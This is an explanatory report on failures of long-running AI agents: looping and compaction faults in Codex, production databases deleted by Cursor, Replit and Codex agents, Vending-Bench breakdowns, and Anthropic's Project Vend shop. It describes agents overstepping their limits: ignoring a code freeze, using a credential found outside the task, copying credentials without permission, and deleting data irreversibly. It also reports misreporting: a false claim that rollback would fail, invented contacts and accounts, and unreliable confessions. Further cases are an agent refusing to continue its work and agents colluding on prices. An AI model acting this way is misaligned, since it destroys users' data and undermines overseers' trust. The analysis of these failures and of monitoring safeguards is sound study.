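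A user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, describes a similar pattern. The agent needed permission for a small piece of work that the plan didn't cover, and it asked four or five times a minute from 3 am to 9 am while nobody was there. Those 1,440 to 1,800 messages used up the allowance on a $200 plan. In the ordinary loop, a question to the user ends the turn, and the agent costs nothing until somebody answers. Goal mode appears to have restarted the agent each time it stopped to ask.

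The user was running GPT-5.5, while the waiting agent at Relux Works ran on Muse Spark 1.3, which OpenAI did not make. The two unrelated models repeated themselves at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the scaffold was the main cause. When s07 ran out of allowance, its screen showed the goal as halted until the user resumed it. Codex could halt a goal the same way when the agent needs an answer.

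Relux Works found that 52 of its own 3,808 sessions from July to September used goal mode, and that these consumed half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. That averages about 570 million tokens for a session with goal mode and 8 million for one without. The gap overstates the waste, because people presumably use goal mode for their longest jobs. Token use during waiting measures the waste more directly. Relux Works puts it at 83 to 188 million tokens an hour, compared with about half a million if the agent had waited efficiently.

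In these sessions, 97.8% of the input came from the cache. At $5 per million tokens, with a 90% discount for cached text, an hour of waiting would cost between $50 and $113. Relux Works paid by subscription instead, and used up its $200 weekly limits 15 times over the summer, typically within a day of the week's start. OpenAI doesn't publish the formula that converts tokens into a share of the allowance. Relux Works first wrote that cached tokens appeared to count in full, but withdrew the claim after readers objected.

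Relux Works sells help with building agent systems, and it hasn't published the session records behind these figures. Its claims about the mechanism are easier to check, because it links them to Codex's public source code. It recommends giving every model the pause tool, waiting for all sub-agents with a single call, and setting a budget for every goal. It had not yet tested these changes at scale.

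### Restarts and compaction

Long runs depend on compaction, but shortening the record can itself become the step that repeats. Suppose the scaffold compacts the record whenever it reaches T tokens, the shortened record has s tokens and each step adds k. The agent then gets about

(T − s)/k

steps between compactions. With a threshold of 200,000 tokens, a shortened record of 50,000 and 2,000 tokens a step, it gets 75. If the shortened record is still 199,000 tokens long, the scaffold has to compact again after every step.

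*GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum from the summer of 2026, describes a problem with compaction in a user's Codex sessions. On 29 July the sessions, whose work included generating images, made about 25,660 model calls and completed no images. The logs recorded 399 compactions that day. Several sessions compacted their records 13 or 14 times within a single minute, or about once every four seconds, which left almost no time for work.

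Sessions also kept restarting. One started 76 times in 29.3 hours, or about once every 23 minutes (the post gives 5.5 minutes, which doesn't fit its own figures). The app repeatedly went blank and asked the user to log in again, and sessions then resumed where they had left off. The user suspects that the app was in a loop of restarts and compactions, and also asks whether logging back in started a second copy of work that was already running. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed. The user had completed larger jobs earlier in July, so the workload alone is less likely to have been the cause.

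The user first described 9.31 billion tokens of traffic as "billed", then corrected this because 97.9% was cached text. The correction makes the report more credible, but the report is still based on one person's analysis of private logs.

The logs contained no errors about logins, quotas or image generation. A cap on failed attempts might therefore never have triggered, since each call could succeed without advancing the job. The user asks whether Codex has a circuit breaker for sessions that make thousands of calls with no result. It would have to measure finished work, which is harder for a program to recognise than an error.

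Compaction can also erase the agent's record of what it has done. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, another forum user describes an agent that announced a set of changes, compacted its record and then announced much the same changes again. It sometimes returned to problems it had already solved. After about nine hours, it had used the entire weekly allowance without finishing the task. The model may have been responding sensibly to a bad summary, since it would be reasonable to redo a fix if the shortened record left out that it was complete. Vaughan lists a related fault in goal mode, where compaction can drop the prompt that restates the objective.

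### The unexplained usage of June 2026

Users can usually see only that their allowance is used up, so it is hard to tell a looping agent from a fault in the service. When Codex allowances drained quickly in late June 2026, OpenAI changed its explanation within days.

Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026) records that OpenAI opened an investigation on 26 June. About six hours later, OpenAI wrote on its status page that some of the reports came from its fraud-prevention systems "incorrectly rate limiting certain accounts", and that the impact appeared limited. Such rate limiting would be a fault in the service alone, since it could lock a user out without the agent doing any extra work. OpenAI marked the incident as resolved on 29 June.

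By then the company was also investigating other causes. Thibault Sottiaux, the product lead for Codex, first wrote that the investigation "hasn't shown users being impacted at large", then reset everyone's limits while it continued. At the end of the month Sottiaux wrote of the findings, "There wasn't one central issue". Codex Resets' *Usage Limit Reset Tracker* reproduces the posts.

The fullest list of the faults is second-hand, from Huxiu. The task splitting, automatic reviews and background retries described earlier made Codex do more work, so they are faults of the scaffold or of the services around it. The other faults affected the usage figures, because OpenAI had recorded some automatic reviews under the wrong model and included requests that never finished in its chart of turns. Huxiu attributes none of these faults to a model's choices and gives no figures for how much each contributed.

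Huxiu describes the automatic reviews as code reviews, but users in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* suggest that they are a second model checking the agent's requests for approval before the agent acts. If they are right, a safeguard was using up users' allowances.

The cost of a run can also jump without any change in the agent's behavior. In an earlier post, Sottiaux traced another fast drain to a change that made long sessions miss the cache after compaction. In a session where 97.8% of the input is normally cached, losing the cache completely would raise input costs about eightfold at API prices.

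Complaints continued after OpenAI declared the June problem fixed, though some probably had ordinary causes. A post in the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread*, apparently from OpenAI's staff, explains that sub-agents, code reviews and scheduled tasks can run in the background while the app looks idle. It says the most common thing to check is Codex's memory feature, which updates its notes after a conversation becomes inactive.

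Other cases are harder for users to resolve. In the same thread, one user checked the logs of 12 sessions from 4 and 5 July and found only GPT-5.4 mini, but the account's usage page for 5 July showed 19 turns on that model and 31 on the more expensive GPT-5.5. The user had also been using GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, which may account for the difference, but the page didn't separate the two products.

OpenAI's metering has also been wrong in customers' favour. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, reports that in November the company told users it had been undercounting the usage from some GPT-6.2 requests. After OpenAI corrected this, the same work used up an allowance sooner.

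## Deleted databases: PocketOS, Replit and the Codex home-directory fault

An agent can delete a company's data with a single tool call. The damage depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo the deletion.

### PocketOS: one call to the wrong volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers rely on. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

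The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the system where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. That required an API token, a key that a program sends with a request to prove it is authorized. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and did not know that it could also delete storage.

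The agent then used `curl`, a program for making web requests, to send Railway a `volumeDelete` command with the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and, according to Crane, Railway's backups of it as well.

PocketOS restored the newest backup Crane could find, which was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated incident entry, describes a 30-hour outage, but this seems to be a misreading. Crane wrote that after more than 30 hours Railway still could not say whether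 it could recover the data, and by then PocketOS was running again from the old backup.

Railway, the hosting company, recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also confirmed the recovery in an email to Live Science, cited in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the two companies then worked on improving Railway's tools.

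### What PocketOS and Railway disagree about

Both sides have a stake in how the incident is described, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its service to people who use agents. They still agree on the command, the token and the lack of any confirmation, which makes this one of the better-supported cases.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this case had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

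Both may be right, because the narrower tokens are limited in where they work, while Crane also objects to what a token can do there. A token for managing the live service's web addresses has to work in production, so even one limited to that environment might have been able to delete the production volume. Railway does offer more detailed permissions through OAuth, a system for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

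Crane was right that no recent backup was visible after the deletion, but one did exist. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab explains that deleting the volume through the API also made its backups appear unavailable to the customer.

Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway's staff knew about this difference before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asks for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before that incident, and an employee replies that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. Railway has since extended the window to API deletions and now also delays deleting backups.

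The model mistakenly treated deleting a volume as a reasonable way to fix a credential mismatch. The token allowed it to do this in production, and the API deleted the volume immediately. If the 48-hour window had been in place, the same mistake with the same token would have caused a short interruption, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes.

Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails against tool calls that could destroy production systems. A guardrail that looks for dangerous commands could easily miss this one, because developers routinely use `curl` for harmless requests and only one word in the message it sent made this request dangerous. Neither Live Science nor Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes a reply from Cursor. Crane notes that in December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged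 a critical bug after an agent ran commands for a user who had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

### Replit: a freeze with nothing to enforce it

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent from Replit, a platform where users build software by describing it, deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and posting about it. Beatrice Nolan's July 2025 Fortune report relies largely on his posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

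The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent ran commands anyway. Afterwards it wrote that it had "panicked" when queries came back empty. The empty results could have led the model to infer that the database was already broken or contained nothing worth keeping, but the only evidence linking the deletion to the queries is the agent's own statement.

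Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, which "should never be possible". Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. Masad also said that the company was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. This suggests that Lemkin's freeze had been a request in the conversation that the software did not enforce.

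Lemkin recovered the deleted data, although the agent had told him that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier state, would not work in this case. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and given up. Replit's improvements to rollback would help such a user only if the recovery option were visible without asking the agent.

### Codex and the home directory

In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. One of them, the investor Matt Shumer, lost "almost ALL" the files on a Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Shumer's screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without moving anything to the Trash.

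Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the fault in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The `HOME` variable stores the location of a user's home directory, the folder that contains their documents and settings. The model tried to change this variable to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

The statement does not explain how the two folders got confused, but there is a simple way for it to happen. A change to `HOME` normally lasts only for the shell session, the running command program, in which someone makes it. If a scaffold starts a new session for each tool call, the change disappears between calls:

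```
first tool call:    HOME=/tmp/work      (temporary folder)
                    ... do the work ...
second tool call:   rm -rf "$HOME"      (HOME is the real folder again)
```

The second command would be correct cleanup if the first setting still applied, so the model could make this mistake just by wrongly assuming that it did.

Codex's default sandbox would normally block such a command. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* says the operating system enforces this sandbox, which typically limits the agent to the current project folder and turns off network access. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, with the sandbox off and no automatic review of risky actions. Shumer acknowledged using that mode.

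Some ordinary jobs give people a reason to turn the sandbox off. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of an earlier model asked Codex to move source code from one drive to another and lost about 240 GB of files. A sandbox limited to one folder would block the deletions, but it would also block the move the user wanted.

OpenAI's Sottiaux wrote that the system should not behave this way even without the sandbox, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that by August Codex checked the target of a deletion before running it, and that OpenAI had made it harder to enter full access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6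 Models* also reports an instruction telling the model not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, and further safety training.

Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database to the same model through a different error. According to eWeek, the agent wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check how the parts of a program work together, and they often empty the database first so that each test starts clean, which is harmless on a test database. A check on `rm` would not have caught this error, but blocking network access would have prevented the loss if the database was on another machine.

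Other companies' models have made similar mistakes. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the data on a user's Mac. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported another loss and attributed it to a "variable collision".

### Warning signs before the release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model on 9 July, described how the model could assume in coding work that actions were allowed "unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited", the tendency behind such accidents. In one internal case, a user authorised it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It could not find them where it looked, so it cleaned up machines 5, 6 and 7, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. In another, when a job could not read its cloud files, the model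 searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. The PocketOS agent, which ran on a different company's model, had done much the same with Railway's token.

OpenAI also tests whether a model can finish a task without overwriting changes that testers have planted. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had previously added cautious instructions to the prompt to improve such scores, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do well without them. The tests are designed to provoke mistakes, so neither figure predicts how often accidents happen in normal use.

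Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, gives rates from simulated use inside OpenAI. Serious unwanted actions rose from 0.003% with GPT-5.5 to 0.019% with Sol. Vaughan describes these as destructive actions and concludes that a heavy user will almost certainly suffer one within a working week. That is too pessimistic. OpenAI's category also includes acts such as uploading code to an unapproved service, and the simulation classified whole turns, each of which can contain hundreds of actions. A person who started 100 turns a day would reach 500 in a working week, and the chance of at least one serious act would be

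1 − (1 − 0.00019)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 9%.

That is still high for a single user, but well short of certainty. OpenAI's staff may also use the model in riskier ways than most customers do.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

PocketOS's agent had written rules, and Lemkin had declared a freeze. In each case, the model received these instructions in its context along with other text, such as the task and error messages. Such instructions make a forbidden tool call less likely, often much less likely, but if the model requests the call anyway, a thin scaffold runs it.

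A permission takes effect later, when a program tries to carry out the call. The operating system or the server checks the request against a setting that the model's output can't change. Sol's mistake about `HOME` would have made no difference inside the sandbox, because the real home directory was outside the folder where Codex could write.

The difference matters most when many people use the same agent. If 5 million Codex users each made 20 requests a week, and the model deleted a home directory once in ten million requests, ten people a week would lose their files. OpenAI could truthfully call such accidents extremely rare. Better instructions might reduce them to one a week, while a sandbox that everyone kept switched on would prevent them all.

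Instructions also leave gaps. The only rule about destructive actions that Crane's agent quoted prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a program that tracks changes to code) and doesn't mention databases or cloud storage. Most people would understand that deleting a live database is worse than deleting some code history, and the agent wrote as much afterwards. But a model that treats anything not prohibited as allowed needs a rule against every harmful action. A permission system can instead block everything except what the job needs.

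The sandbox lets an agent change files in the project folder so that it can do its job, but this also allows it to delete the whole project. Vaughan describes a user who lost a project this way in April 2026. The agent was rewriting a program in another language, decided that the rewrite was complete enough, and deleted the old version. Codex's automatic review approved the command.

A second model does that review, so it is another judgement rather than a fixed boundary. According to Vaughan, OpenAI's alignment team found that it catches 96.1% of malicious behaviour, so it misses about one case in 26. It may do better or worse on honest mistakes. Another layer in Codex blocks commands that match a list of known dangerous patterns, and OpenAI extended the list two days after the first major news report on the deletions. Vaughan rightly warns that such a list can't cover every way to write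 a destructive command.

A boundary also has to cover every credential the agent can read. PocketOS gave its agent a task in staging, but a file the agent could read held a key to production. The AWS key in the DN42 scan had no limits either, though the operator had knowingly given it to the agent.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the action by text message or email. Typing the name would be a weak test, since an agent that can find a volume's ID can probably find its name. A text message to a person's phone would be much stronger. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't require the service to determine who sent the request, but someone must notice the loss in time.

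### What the confessions are worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as proof, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". Lemkin's agent similarly wrote of "a catastrophic failure on my part".

These statements are weak evidence of why the agents acted. When a user asks for an explanation, the scaffold sends the model the record of the run with the new question at the end, and the model writes a likely answer. It may have no better access to the cause of the earlier call than a person reading the same record. The question also affects the answer, since an upset user who asks about broken rules is inviting an apology. Live Science notes that earlier studies found that agents can try to please the user.

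Crane's agent wrote in its confession that it had not read Railway's documentation, which can be checked against a log of its tool calls. It also treated the rule about git commands as a rule against deleting the database, though the rule doesn't cover that. Its statement that it guessed is harder to test. It may have deleted the database because of a guess, or it may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to and only given the guess as a reason afterwards.

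The Replit case gives a stronger reason for doubt. The agent's statement about rollback, a function Lemkin could test, was false, so its untestable account of its own "panic" isn't reliable either. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight, "I would have challenged that".

In the December 2025 Claude Code case quoted by Willison (2025), Claude also gave the explanation, but it was reading a log. The log contained a command to delete three project folders, followed by `~/`, which stands for the user's home directory. The command shows why the files disappeared, but not why the model added `~/`.

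A model's written reasoning before it acts is better evidence than an apology afterwards. OpenAI found that monitors that could read this reasoning detected unwanted behaviour substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. In OpenAI's test of destructive actions, Sol often described its planned deletions in its reasoning. Reasoning can still leave things out, and in other tests Sol's gave less warning than GPT-5.5's.

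Replaying the run would test the cause more directly. OpenAI's simulations let a model continue a task from a recorded point. Someone with Crane's full record could do the same from just before the deletion, running it many times unchanged and many times with the volume clearly labelled as production. If the agent stopped deleting the volume when it was labelled, that would support its explanation that it had guessed wrong about staging.

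## Simulated shops and long tasks: errors that cause further errors

The PocketOS agent was mistaken about what it was deleting, and it did the damage in a single call. In a longer run, an agent can base many later actions on a wrong total or delivery date in the record, and each action may be reasonable given that error.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that one failed step ruins the task. The chance that n steps all succeed is then

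pⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Testers would barely notice this improvement on single steps, but it more than doubles the success rate on the whole task.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

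H = ln s / ln p.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy the task can be about 693 steps long, and at 99.99% about 6,931. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The formula assumes the agent never repairs a mistake, which is too pessimistic. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting harm, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Coding agents often recover this way because a failed test shows them that something is wrong.

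The formula also assumes that the error rate stays constant. If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, the chance of a flawless run doesn't change, because a flawless run contains no earlier mistakes. The higher error rate affects only runs that have already gone wrong and need to recover. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% afterwards. If the first mistake comes at step 20 of 100, the agent will make about eight more in the remaining 80 steps, compared with fewer than one at the original rate.

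### Do models err more after seeing their own errors?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a long but simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes down the new total.

The main test used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models stayed almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty was in combining these operations while keeping track of the total.

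Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the growing number of the model's own errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers gave each model an artificial record of its earlier answers, with a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Every record had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy between them had to come from the errors.

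Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since after a series of wrong answers another wrong answer is likely.

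Larger models overcame only the problem of length. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they also got worse as the researchers added them. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer held steady at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded finishing tasks correctly, or because the test removed their earlier reasoning from the record, so they approached each turn afresh.

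Telling models to recheck their totals at every turn helped much less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models often failed at the check itself, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this suits a running total, which needs only the latest figure, more than a task that depends on information from hours earlier.

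The test of reasoning models counts an addition as correct even if the model started from a wrong total. A model could therefore score perfectly at turn 100 even though its total is still wrong because of an error at turn 3. A model that avoids self-conditioning doesn't become more likely to make mistakes after making one, but the first mistake remains, and a single wrong total in a company's ledger may be expensive.

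There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks too. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and found something similar in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world). These are rough estimates, because whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

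### A vending machine and the FBI

The best-known example of an agent building on its own mistake comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which puts various models in charge of a simulated vending machine business. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety. A basic loop shows the model the last 30,000 tokens of its record and lets it save notes. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email and sets prices, while a sub-agent simulates the person who would stock the machine and collect the cash. Software generates the suppliers' replies and the customers' purchases. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens.

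Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth over five runs, at $2,218. A person who played once, for five hours, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong over a delivery. On the morning of the expected arrival date in the supplier's confirmation email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine. But deliveries could come later in the day, and the sub-agent found nothing to stock and reported errors. The agent could have solved this by checking the inventory again later or waiting for the email that announces a delivery.

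The agent treated the errors as a system failure. It had also misread the rules, believing that the business would fail after 10 days without sales, when the actual condition was 10 consecutive days of unpaid fees. Because of these two mistakes, it treated a late delivery as an emergency with a deadline. At message 190 it searched the web for emergency contacts, and at message 193 it wrote to an "Executive Team" that did not exist. At message 245 it gave formal notice that the business was closing.

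The notice was only an email and did not close the business, so the simulation kept charging $2 a day. The agent treated the business as closed and, at message 311, reported the fees as unauthorised. By message 359, it was calling them a "cyber financial crime" in an email to the FBI.

Whenever the model replied without a tool call, the scaffold sent a standard reminder to continue the mission. At message 391 the agent refused, saying "the business is dead". It wrote later replies as an entry in a crime database and a declaration from the laws of physics. The run ended at message 1,076, almost 700 messages after the refusal, so it had also become a runaway loop.

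Many of the run's steps follow from the ones before, though the run looks incoherent as a whole. The agent's early messages probably dropped out of the 30,000-token window long before the end, but its conclusions stayed in the window because it kept restating them. Showing a model only recent text therefore gives less protection against an earlier mistake when the recent text repeats it. A summary made during compaction could also preserve a false belief.

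The agent calculated that the fees had cost it $24. The damage was small because its emails stayed inside the simulation. An agent with a real email account could have sent the same accusations to real people, and one with the DN42 operator's AWS key could have spent real money responding to an emergency that did not exist.

In its worst run, o3-mini also assumed that goods in transit had arrived. Later, for about 1,300 messages, it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the scaffold could not carry out. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before its goods came, and concluded that the supplier had kept the money. It threatened the supplier with legal action every day, and its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

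Backlund and Petersson found that most failures started with a misread delivery. The formula pⁿ fits these failures poorly because it assumes that mistakes are independent, whereas one ambiguous date misled several different models. Rewording the confirmation email might have prevented more failures than a small improvement in the models.

Agents rarely recovered, but one running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did. At message 245, it announced that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an old email and worked out that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then restocked the machine and made some sales. The same reminders that prolonged Sonnet's pointless run kept this run going long enough for the agent to recover. A cap on messages without a tool call would probably have ended both runs.

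The researchers also checked whether long contexts alone caused the failures. Across nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day the agent's memory filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Context length alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but averages from nine models aren't enough to identify the real cause. The running-total experiment is better evidence that earlier errors matter, although its task is much simpler.

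### What newer models earn

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. The new version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Newer models do well in it. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500.

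Andon Labs also has a competitive version, in which several agents run rival machines. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished the August test with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents could email one another and began to coordinate prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price-fixing is a separate problem, but these agents were still running businesses in a test that lasted a simulated year, whereas in the original benchmark even Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average.

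Rare collapses are hard to detect from these balances, because a high average can include failed runs. Sonnet had the best average in the original benchmark, although it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Five runs are also unlikely to include an uncommon failure. If a model collapses in one run out of 100, the chance of seeing a collapse in five runs is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending simulation, adds that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

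### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with real goods and customers in 2025. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and staff stocked the shelves at its request. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

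Corrections did not always last. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost all the customers were Anthropic staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A correction is only one of many things in the record that can influence the agent, including each new customer's request for a discount.

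On 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

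The agent then noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting, which never happened, where the security team said someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After telling staff this story, the agent went back to running the shop normally, although it had replaced one false belief with another that happened to be harmless. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended, so this recovery gives little reason to expect that an agent would recover from a similar episode.

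The shop did much better later in the year, and weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, according to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase. Anthropic had switched to newer models and changed the scaffold. The inventory system now always displayed what the agent had paid for each item, and the prompt required the agent to look up prices and delivery times before offering a new product. Such measures give the agent fresh facts from outside its own record, so it is less likely to base a sale on an earlier guess. Anthropic counts the required procedures among its most effective changes, though it made many changes at once and staff had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts.

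Putting a second agent in charge worked less well. Anthropic added a "CEO", running on the same underlying model, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. By the earlier arithmetic, a checker that caught nine mistakes in ten would greatly extend an agent's reliable range, but only if it didn't make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic concluded that these two agents shared many blind spots. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, each building on the other's last message. The company curbed this with firmer prompts.

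### Longer tasks and rare failures

Agents can now complete far longer jobs than these early shopkeepers could. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model is likely to complete half the time. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the best models at around 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

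An agent is unlikely to complete a task that would take a human 27 hours without making a mistake. If the task takes 2,000 steps and the agent never corrects its mistakes, it must make fewer than one error in 2,800 steps to have an even chance of success. Successful agents probably make more errors than that and correct them. The 2025 paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Yang, Liu and Sun's 2026 results on repeated tool calls are consistent with this, but Otani and colleagues' results show that an agent can still repeat itself when a tool is unreliable.

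Agents recover best when they get feedback showing that they are wrong. METR's coding tasks have automatic checks, and an agent can often run tests as it works. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes weaker results on work that requires judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. OpenAI likewise found that its models did worse on jobs its employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, time horizon estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally.

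The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a similar error here, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate was much more robust.

Even if the figure is exact, it is the task length at which the model fails half the time. Most users want better odds, and the length of task a model can handle falls quickly as the required reliability rises. If the risk of failure were constant per hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability would manage about 8.7 hours at 80% and only 23 minutes at 99%. Real failure rates are not constant, so these numbers are illustrative. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately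 would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

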